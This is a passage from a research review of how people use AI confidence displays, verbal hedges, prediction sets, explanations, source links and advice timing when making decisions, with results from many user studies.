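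Coarse labels such as "high" and "low" are quick to read, but the designer decides where one ends and the next begins. In display B, "low" would stand for 40 per cent, so the user should keep her own answer. If it stood for 60 per cent, she should follow the AI, but she can't tell from the label which is meant. A label may also do little to offset the influence of a verdict printed next to it. In Jain and colleagues' study, the more practised fact-checkers did worse when they saw the AI's reasoning, judgement and confidence label than when they had no help.

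### Hedges in words

Language models mostly express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

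All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the order of neighbouring phrases means little. The last row is more informative. Someone who is 95 per cent confident is also literally "not 100% sure", yet people treated the phrase, with its "maybe", as a reason to ignore the answer almost entirely. If a model added it to every answer as a polite caution, people would ignore a lot of good advice.

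An experiment in September 2023 tested hedges in realistic answers. In it, 404 Americans answered eight yes/no medical questions using any source they liked. Most also received answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. In one group, a random half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, a random half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

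| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

Only the first-person hedges clearly improved accuracy over unhedged answers. They restored most of the accuracy lost to the bad advice, though people without the AI still scored highest. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25.

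The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. People in the first-person group were right on 73.6 per cent of the questions where the AI did not hedge and 75.7 per cent of those where it did. The hedges therefore seem to have worked mainly as a general reminder that the AI could be wrong. Such a reminder helps when an AI is wrong half the time, but it could do more harm than good when the AI is right 95 per cent of the time.

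Hedges work better than a general reminder only if they appear on the doubtful answers, and current models don't reliably put them there. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, concludes that deployed models seldom hedge unless asked, and that when asked they tend to overstate their confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites work in which models hedge often, but their hedges don't track how certain they are. The papers differ on how often models hedge, but by both accounts readers can't depend on the wording.

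Asking a model to state its confidence as a number has had similar problems. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study which found that models stated an average confidence of 94 per cent whatever the quality of their explanations. It also describes a 2025 study which found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. Users may therefore learn less about the odds when the stakes are high.

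### What readers think a model knows

A model's internal probabilities can help show how likely its answer is to be right, even when the text of the answer doesn't. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' internal probabilities with the judgments of 301 participants across several experiments. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

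The models' internal probabilities, which readers didn't see, separated right from wrong answers fairly well (AUROC 0.75 to 0.78). Readers' own estimates were not much better than guessing (about 0.59 to 0.60). Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They picked them to cover all levels of model confidence, which left the models right on only about half of the multiple-choice questions. A reader with a sound idea of how these models usually performed would also have overestimated their accuracy on this set. The choice of questions explains less easily why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

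Other participants read answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some answers then gave a long explanation, some a short one and some none. For GPT-3.5, these answers were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long. Readers' confidence followed the wording, as it should, but it also rose with length. Long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.57 when there was no explanation). Designers who want readers to notice a model's uncertainty should therefore be wary of surrounding it with text.

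Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Participants had chosen the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time. As in the census experiment, they could recognize a doubtful answer but had no better one. This analysis was also a simulation. No participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so none had the chance to learn that the wording was reliable.

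The three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, are old, and newer models may differ in how well their confidence predicts their errors. The effect of length comes from how people read, so it may well persist with newer models.

### Graphics and highlighting

Graphics can show where an AI's output is uncertain. A band around a forecast shows the range of plausible values, and colour can mark the least certain parts of a text. But readers may assume that unmarked passages have been verified, or rely on the marks instead of checking.

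*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found, in a large experiment with a language model, that marking uncertainty on individual words and word fragments made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at finding its errors. When uncertainty was marked on the relations stated in an answer, people clicked fewer links, ran fewer web searches and reported relying on the AI more. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

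In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants felt less confident in their decisions when the display showed how uncertain the forecasts were (p = 0.011), and adding the record of past forecasts did not restore their confidence. Lower confidence isn't necessarily a fault, since an uncertain forecast should make a scheduler less sure. In this small study, confidence had no clear relation to how well people did the task (p = 0.232), so a designer who chose the display that made people most confident could easily choose the wrong one.

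### Sets of possible answers

An AI can also express doubt by offering several answers. *Conformal prediction* is a method for building such sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, for example 90 per cent of the time. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Take past cases with known answers that the AI did not train on, say 99 of them.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the AI assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the right answer surprised the AI.
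3. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, include every answer with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every answer to which the AI gives a probability of at least 15 per cent.

A patient with probabilities of 92, 5 and 3 per cent for three diagnoses gets a set containing only the first, while one with 45, 35 and 20 per cent gets all three. The hit rate holds because, if the new case comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among them, so it falls in the lowest 90 at least 90 per cent of the time. The AI's probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to hold, although poor ones produce large, unhelpful sets.

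A prediction set's 90 per cent guarantee is an average over many cases. If four-fifths of cases are common, sets that contain the answer for 98 per cent of common cases and 58 per cent of rare ones still average 90 per cent. The most common misreading is that a particular set has a 90 per cent chance of containing the answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) finds this mistake even in published research.

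The guarantee is also an average over the sets of past cases the designer might have collected, so the real hit rate with any one set can differ from 90%. With 99 cases, it will typically be about 3 percentage points above or below 90%, and with 999, about 1 point. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may be tempted to use too few cases because the guarantee holds in theory for any number.

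In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether people benefit from conformal sets. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three conditions: no help, a fixed list of three answers, or a conformal set that included the right answer about as often as the list did. People with conformal sets were the most accurate in all three tasks. When judging the emotion in online comments, for example, they were right 59.1 per cent of the time, against 55.4 per cent for people with the fixed lists. Sets containing a single answer helped most.

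However, the AI's top answer alone was right on 67.2 per cent of those comments, and it also beat assisted people on one of the other two tasks. Participants also learned the correct answer after every decision, which gave them a chance to learn how far to trust sets of different sizes, but many real users never get this feedback.

Sets can become too long to use. In the image-labelling experiment, 56 per cent of ordinary photographs in the pool had a set of at most one label, but about 5 per cent had a set of more than 60 labels. Length also makes safety claims harder to judge, because a set of every possible answer would always contain the right one. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that when an AI's top answer about a cancer was wrong, the set contained the right one in 79.7 per cent of cases. In one of its examples, the set was still informative because the three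 remaining options differed mainly in the status of one protein, HER2, which showed which test could settle the matter. The work did not test whether clinicians would act on such information.

A set also leaves out how likely each answer is. If a doctor sees "psoriasis or melanoma", she may want to investigate the melanoma even if psoriasis is more likely, because a missed melanoma does much more harm. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the probability of melanoma. If the AI's probabilities are well calibrated and the doctor knows nothing that the AI doesn't, the probabilities are all she needs, and replacing them with a set can only remove information.

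### Confidence that fits what the user knows

Users often do know something that the AI doesn't, and then even perfectly calibrated confidence can mislead them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove this for yes/no decisions. An invented example shows how it happens. An AI displays the chance that a patient has a disease, and a doctor has already formed her own view:

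| | AI displays 40% | AI displays 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts the disease | 24 of 80 ill (30%) | 8 of 20 ill (40%) |
| Doctor suspects the disease | 16 of 20 ill (80%) | 52 of 80 ill (65%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 ill | 60 of 100 ill |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's suspicions are informative. But among the patients she suspects, those with the *lower* AI figure are more often ill. This could happen if, when the figure is low, she suspects the disease only after noticing a telling sign that isn't in the record. When the figure is higher, her suspicion may come from the same recorded symptoms the AI used.

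Suppose the treatment is so harsh that it is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 70 per cent. The doctor should treat the suspected patients marked 40 per cent and leave those marked 60 per cent untreated. But any sensible doctor reading the display would take a higher figure as a stronger reason to treat, so she could never find the best policy.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's own confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. The doctor first records whether she suspects the disease. For the patients she suspects have it, the AI then displays 80 per cent instead of 40 in the first column, and 65 instead of 60 in the second. Higher figures then always mean a higher chance of disease, so she can treat everyone whose figure is above 70. The designer has to collect the user's view before the AI shows its figure,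 and needs enough past cases to fill every cell of the table.

Their first evidence came from 15,063 existing judgements by 471 people on four tasks. People with the AI did better than the AI alone only when identifying cities from photographs, the task with the fewest conflicts of the kind in the table. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak support.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) followed up with a card game played by 703 participants. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black. The player then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's estimate and could change the guess. For one group, the researchers chose visible cards that tended to repeat the AI's errors. Players in this group who started with the worse guess switched to the better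 one less often than such players in the other groups, by at least 15 percentage points.

Recalibrating the AI's confidence figures for the disadvantaged group gained only about 2 points, a smaller difference than came from changing the evidence people had. So far, finding users who have independent information looks more valuable than adjusting the confidence display to suit them, although a finer recalibration with more data might achieve more.

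### Choosing a format and testing it

A designer should first measure the AUROC of the AI's confidence on past cases. If it is close to 0.5, a confidence figure for each case will only distract users, and it is better to state the AI's overall accuracy. If it is higher, the designer should correct the calibration and compare the AI with unaided users at each level of confidence. If users are no better than the AI even on its least certain answers, as in the census experiment, no format is likely to help them outperform the AI.

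If the comparison is favourable, the format should suit what the user has to do:

| The user's task | Format to try first |
|---|---|
| Weigh a chance against the cost of a mistake | A percentage or a count out of 100, with the cases it refers to |
| Pick one of many answers, some of which she can rule out | A prediction set, with probabilities if they are calibrated |
| Read an answer in conversation | A short hedge at the start, chosen by measured confidence, with a figure |
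| Plan around an amount, such as staff needed next week | A range on a chart |

The first test is whether people understand the display. The designer can ask users, "Of 100 answers marked like this one, how many would be right?" and compare their replies with the true figure. This will identify phrases that people misunderstand, such as "not 100% sure", before they do harm.

The second test is whether people act on the confidence they are shown. The designer randomly assigns people to see no confidence values, the real values, or the real values shuffled among the cases. She uses old cases because the shuffled values are deliberately misleading. If the display works, people who see the real values will follow the AI more when its confidence is high and less when it is low, and they will be more accurate than both other groups. If the shuffled values help just as much, the display is acting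 as a general warning, like the random hedges on medical questions, and a single sentence about the AI's error rate might work as well.

The possible gain is often small, so the test has to concentrate on the cases where the display can help. Display B could add at most 3 right answers per 100 over following the AI every time, all from the 20 harder cases. The designer can make half of the test cases hard ones and then weight the results to match the real proportion of hard cases. She should recheck the calibration whenever the AI or the mix of cases changes, because users can't tell from the screen when answers marked "90 per cent" have become right only 70 per cent of the time.

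## Explaining an answer and making it quick to check

A confidence figure shows how often answers like this one are wrong, but not whether this one is wrong or where the mistake is. Designers have hoped that explanations would help users find mistakes in individual answers, because a wrong answer should tend to come with a bad reason that the user can notice.

Early experiments seemed to support this, because people made better decisions with an AI that explained its answers than alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments had usually been far more accurate than the people. In one, people judging the nutritional content of food were right 46 per cent of the time alone and 74 per cent with the AI's explained answers, but the AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time. The explanations might have helped people think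 or just persuaded them to copy a better answer.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered the law school admission questions described earlier. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions.

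As with the law school questions, people working with the AI judged reviews better than either did alone, but explanations didn't clearly help more than the confidence figure alone. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues also tried giving reasons for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure, and this didn't clearly help either.

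### When a check is worth the time

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, rather than accepting anything that comes with a reason out of laziness or bias. In many experiments, reading the explanation critically takes about as much effort as doing the task from scratch, so the explanation gives people little reason to check.

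Suppose an AI's answers are wrong 5 per cent of the time. Checking one takes 4 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, and a missed error costs 60 minutes to put right later. A check then saves

0.05 × 0.80 × 60 = 2.4 minutes

on average, which is less than the 4 minutes it takes. Now suppose the designer adds a link to the exact passage that supports each answer, and this cuts the check to 1 minute. Over 100 answers, the totals are:

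| | No checks | 4-minute checks | 1-minute checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Minutes spent checking | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| Minutes lost to missed errors | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total minutes lost** | 300 | 460 | 160 |

Without the link, it is rational for a user to skip every check. The five wrong answers she accepts don't show over-reliance, because a rational user with the same information would have accepted them too. Adding the link makes it worthwhile to check every answer.

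The 4-minute check is worthwhile only if more than 8.3 per cent of answers are wrong, and the 1-minute check only if more than 2.1 per cent are. So as an AI improves, checks have to get quicker for people to keep making them. People can also use good confidence figures to choose which answers to check. If 20 of the 100 answers have a 17 per cent chance of being wrong and the other 80 have a 2 per cent chance, a 4-minute check is worthwhile for the doubtful ones, where it saves about 8 minutes on average, but not for the rest, where it saves about 1 minute.

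The calculation also depends on who bears the consequences of a missed error. If the error would harm a patient but not affect the clinician, she may skip checks that the clinic would want her to make.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to pick which of four possible exits a maze's starting point led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

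In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced these mistakes, as the cost-benefit account predicts, because following a line through such a maze is easier than solving it. A route written out in words ("left, up, right, up") contained the same information but took more effort to follow, and people given it accepted wrong exits about as often as people with no explanation.

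In another experiment, people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate. But the bonus that Jain and colleagues offered their fact-checkers didn't stop them from following wrong advice.

One display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who used it accepted a wrong exit. The group was small and the experiment exploratory, but the result suggests that people will reject an answer once they can see that it is wrong. Mistakes made by real systems are seldom as easy to see as a route crossing a wall.

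### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation can help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A route through a maze does this. So does a sentence quoted from a trusted encyclopedia saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, because the reader needs nothing else to confirm the answer.

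Most explanations in the research literature don't make an answer quick to check. An AI that calls a film review positive might highlight "the special effects wowed me", but the review may end by calling the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to find out, which is the task she started with. A correct answer can also come with a bad explanation, and a reader who rejects the answer for that reason makes a new mistake. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to solve the problem herself.

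Fok and Weld listed 29 earlier results in support. In five of them, they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, they judged that it did not. The pair did not outperform both the person and the AI alone in 21 of these, and in the remaining three it did so even without explanations. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and some of those decisions were close. For example, they counted written arguments about long texts as unverifiable in one study and as verifiable in another, where people could question the AI.

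An explanation often lets the user verify an answer only in part. If the AI's route crosses a wall, its reason is wrong, but its exit might still be the right one. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld suggest showing the shortest route to each exit, so that the user can compare them. Some answers can't be verified at all when the decision is made. No explanation can establish whether a defendant will commit another crime, because this depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

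The argument also bears on *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation matches the way the model reached its answer. Researchers have worked hard to make explanations faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether an explanation makes sense to people, and from utility, which is whether it helps them do something. It warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. How the AI found a route out of the maze doesn't affect whether the route is valid. A faithful explanation is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the AI will work on new mazes.

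### Sources and contradictions in a chatbot's answers

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and many now add links to web pages. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested these two features, separately and together, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 Americans eight yes/no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered every question and got half wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

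The first three columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last is a projection for an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, assuming people would treat its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy with a 95% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 65% |
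| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 75% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 71% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 77% |

In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a designer wants.

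The best display depends on the AI's accuracy. Sources alone did best in the experiment, but with a highly accurate AI, getting people to accept right answers matters more, so adding an explanation helps. A rough projection suggests that a product with a good model should show both sources and an explanation.

When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65 per cent of the time. Adding an explanation reduced this to 28 per cent, about the same as for right answers.

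Verification only partly explains the benefit of sources, because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5 per cent for people who had no sources. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so opening the links may account for only part of the difference. Most people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, although the pages were generally accurate. When a link goes to a whole page, the reader still has to find the relevant sentence.

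Links also carry a risk, because people were more confident in their answers when a wrong answer came with sources. Several participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Kim and colleagues chose real, relevant pages, but they cite earlier work which found that AI search engines often attach sources that don't support the statement, and that ChatGPT sometimes invented sources. A reader who seldom clicks will trust these sources as much as good ones.

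Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it didn't. A visible mistake evidently helps people reject a wrong answer, but most still missed or ignored it. With only three such explanations, the difference could also come from the particular questions.

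### Evidence in the same window

People check sources much more often when they don't have to leave the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Participants could open two pieces of evidence for each claim by clicking boxes beside the verdict. Only three never opened any, and 64 per cent opened both for every claim. Participants knew that their task was to judge the AI, which must also have encouraged them to look.

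The experiment compared explanations that gave reasons for the AI's verdict with explanations that gave reasons for its uncertainty, such as a conflict between two pieces of evidence. A third group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. In one example, the AI rejected a claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The explanation of the verdict quoted a passage saying that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The explanation of uncertainty listed phrases that agreed or clashed with the claim, including a match between "expended to" and "invested in building". A reader could probably do little with that, and some participants found such explanations contradictory and confused.

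Neither explanation clearly changed how often people used the AI's verdict:

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Explanations made people less likely to read all the evidence, probably because a summary takes less effort to read. Skipping evidence could be harmful if the summary is wrong. But in this experiment, people with explanations used wrong verdicts about as often as people without them, though it could have missed a modest difference.

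Warren and colleagues credit the evidence for people's fairly good judgement, but their experiment had no group without it, so it can't show how much the evidence helped. Participants also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing "more research", but they never had to do the research, so caution took no extra work. Someone with a queue of claims to get through might accept more verdicts.

### Pointing out what people have overlooked

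An explanation might also help by giving people information they haven't taken into account. The usual explanation of a numerical prediction isn't designed to do this. SHAP, a common method, divides the prediction among the features of the case. For a house, it might show that having no fireplace lowered the AI's estimate by $13,300. This adds nothing if people already allow for fireplaces in their own estimates.

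Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, developed a version of SHAP that looks for the overlooked part. It extends the measure from the deepfake study to single cases, on the idea that if people use a piece of information, it will show up in their decisions. In simplified form, the method works as follows:

1. Collect people's unaided estimates on cases with known answers.
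2. Calculate how well a rational user could do if she knew only those estimates. Call this R(D).
3. Calculate how well she could do if she knew the AI's prediction too. Call this R(D, V).
4. Take the difference, R(D, V) − R(D), as the value that the AI adds to what people already use.
5. For a particular case, divide this value among the features by working out how much each one contributes to it, averaged over every order in which the AI could have learned them. Highlight the features with the largest shares.

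Suppose an AI prices a house $40,000 below the average, with $25,000 of the difference due to its small size and $15,000 to its age. Ordinary SHAP would rank size first. If people's guesses already reflect size but not age, the new method would highlight age.

In the experiment, 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six features and the other used only the four that people could understand. The two were about equally accurate, but the AI that used all six could improve people's estimates more.

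With the first AI, people's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation, by 5.88 with ordinary SHAP, and by 6.94 when highlights marked the overlooked features as well. Ordinary explanations therefore had no measurable benefit, while the highlights reduced error by about one more point.

With the second AI, the error fell by only 5.31 points when people saw the highlights. The average drop across all three displays was 5.96 points, so the other two must have averaged about 6.3. Highlights seem to have slightly reduced the improvement when the AI had little to add.

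Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising two features. The highlights also show what people in general overlook, which a particular user, such as a specialist, may already have noticed.

A highlighted feature can improve people's estimates of a house price even though nobody can verify the price from it, so Fok and Weld's principle doesn't cover every way an explanation can help. Guo and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Fok and Weld, whose claim is about a person and an AI together doing better than either alone, because Guo and colleagues measured only the improvement over people's first guesses. For numerical estimates, it may be enough to show the user which part of the AI's information is new.

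### Fluent explanations from language models

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better-written explanations would help, using 320 participants. Half predicted people's incomes from census data, and half predicted whether students would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

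Accuracy didn't clearly differ between the four displays (p = 0.44), and neither did the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). In some groups, the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, so those groups became less selective about when to follow the AI. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed decisions down. They also had a weaker effect on reliance, perhaps because people found them overdone.

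An experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing them one at a time. Twenty-seven people worked on visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel. They answered first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a written argument or a heatmap of the image areas that had influenced the AI.

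| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer improved people's accuracy without raising their confidence, while the explanation raised only their confidence. A product team that judged the two by asking users how sure they felt would have wrongly concluded that the explanation helped more.

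In a second experiment, 100 people in five groups worked on similar puzzles. Accuracy was 24.6 per cent without the AI and between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent with it. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities made no clear difference. A rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer, would have scored 69.5 per cent. The researchers worked out this rule after the experiment, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

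The third experiment had a very different result. Eighty people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was right on six out of ten:

| What people saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
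| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, and people beat the AI's 60 per cent accuracy only with this display. The expert explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' study, again helped little.

The difference between the tasks may be due to how much effort checking takes. A reader can compare a written argument about a logic question with the question's text, one step at a time, but has to translate an argument about a visual pattern back into the picture, much like the written directions through the maze. If so, Fok and Weld were too quick to class arguments about law school questions as unverifiable, and readers can check an argument that is good enough.

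The result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. Each group had only 20 people, who answered ten questions each. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment doesn't show that people with explanations did better than people alone. The AI's explanations of its wrong answers may also have happened to be weak on these questions.

### Why the pooled results look better

Vaccaro and colleagues found in their October 2026 update that people gained more from generative AI, compared with working alone, when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). This finding and those from the experiments in which explanations did not improve accuracy can both be true, although they seem to conflict.

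The first reason is that the update compares people who have the AI with people who don't. People gain from following a more accurate AI more often, even if they choose at random when to follow it. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, an explanation that leads a person to follow the AI in a random 60 per cent of disagreements instead of 30 per cent raises her score from 73 to 76 per cent, which is still below the AI's 80 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues report the link between explanations and gains over people alone, but not a link between explanations and synergy.

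The tasks also differ, because the update covers writing and other creative work as well as decisions, and it includes speed and quality as outcomes, not just accuracy. An explanation of how to improve a paragraph gives the writer ideas she can use, but an explanation of a yes/no answer may add nothing useful to the answer itself.

The studies with explanations may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to explanations. For instance, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so the link could arise if studies with explanations used fewer online workers. The link is exploratory, like the update's finding about dividing the work. Experiments that use the same AI and questions, and randomly assign people to see an explanation or not, give better evidence of what the explanation does.

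### Designing the check

The form of the check depends on the kind of answer:

| Answer | What to show | What the check will miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fact from a document | The supporting passage, in the same window | Errors in the document, or other documents that disagree |
| A calculation | The figures and steps, side by side | Wrong figures at the start |
| The best of several options | The same details for the closest alternatives | An option that isn't on the list |
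| A forecast | The AI's confidence, and information that users tend to overlook | Whether this forecast will come true |

Software can do some of the checking before the user sees the answer, such as confirming that a quotation appears in the cited page or recalculating a percentage from the figures in the text. In the Brazil example, it could have added a note beside the answer that 213 million is only about half of 430 million. Like the blue line in the maze, this would make the answer quicker to check. The user still has to read the quotation, because a real quotation may not support the claim.

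The designer can find out whether the check is worth making by giving users a set of old cases, some with known errors, then timing each check and counting how many errors users catch. In the earlier calculation, a 1-minute check saved time overall because it caught 80 per cent of errors. If users who follow the link catch only 30 per cent, each check takes 1 minute but saves only 0.9 minutes on average, so they would be right to stop checking.

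## Choosing when advice and alerts appear

A user is more likely to notice a mistake in an AI's answer if she has a view of her own to compare it with, and whether she has one depends partly on when the answer appears. If she sees the answer first, it may act as an anchor, which means that her judgement starts from it and doesn't move far enough away. Her own first answer can also become an anchor, and then she gives good advice too little weight. A designer can choose between four timings:

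| Timing | Likely anchor | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | The AI's answer | Usually the lowest |
| Own answer first | The person's answer | She has to work through every case herself |
| Advice on request | The AI's answer, but only if she asks | Small, though asking interrupts her work |
| Advice after a delay | Her own answer, if she uses the wait to form one | The length of the delay |

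In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved their estimates about halfway toward the AI's on average, and the AI's advice influenced them more under time pressure. Moving halfway can be reasonable, since the average of two equally good estimates is often better than either. More time seems to reduce the AI's influence. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) report that in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people with more time per case relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's prediction.

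### Answering before the advice appears

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's flags with the image. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first, then saw the flags and could revise. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 per cent of the time and the second group 65 per cent.

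On the findings where radiologists seldom disagree, so that the answer key is most reliable, accuracy was as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 96% | 62% |
| Own answer first | 94% | 66% |

Answering before seeing the AI's advice made the radiologists agree with it less, whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy therefore changed little, at 90 per cent when they answered first and 91 per cent when they saw the advice first. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because only 7 per cent of the possible findings were present and a radiologist who reported none would have scored 93 per cent.

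The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice later changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with the AI's. If people rarely revise their answers, a second look at the case with the AI's advice adds little.

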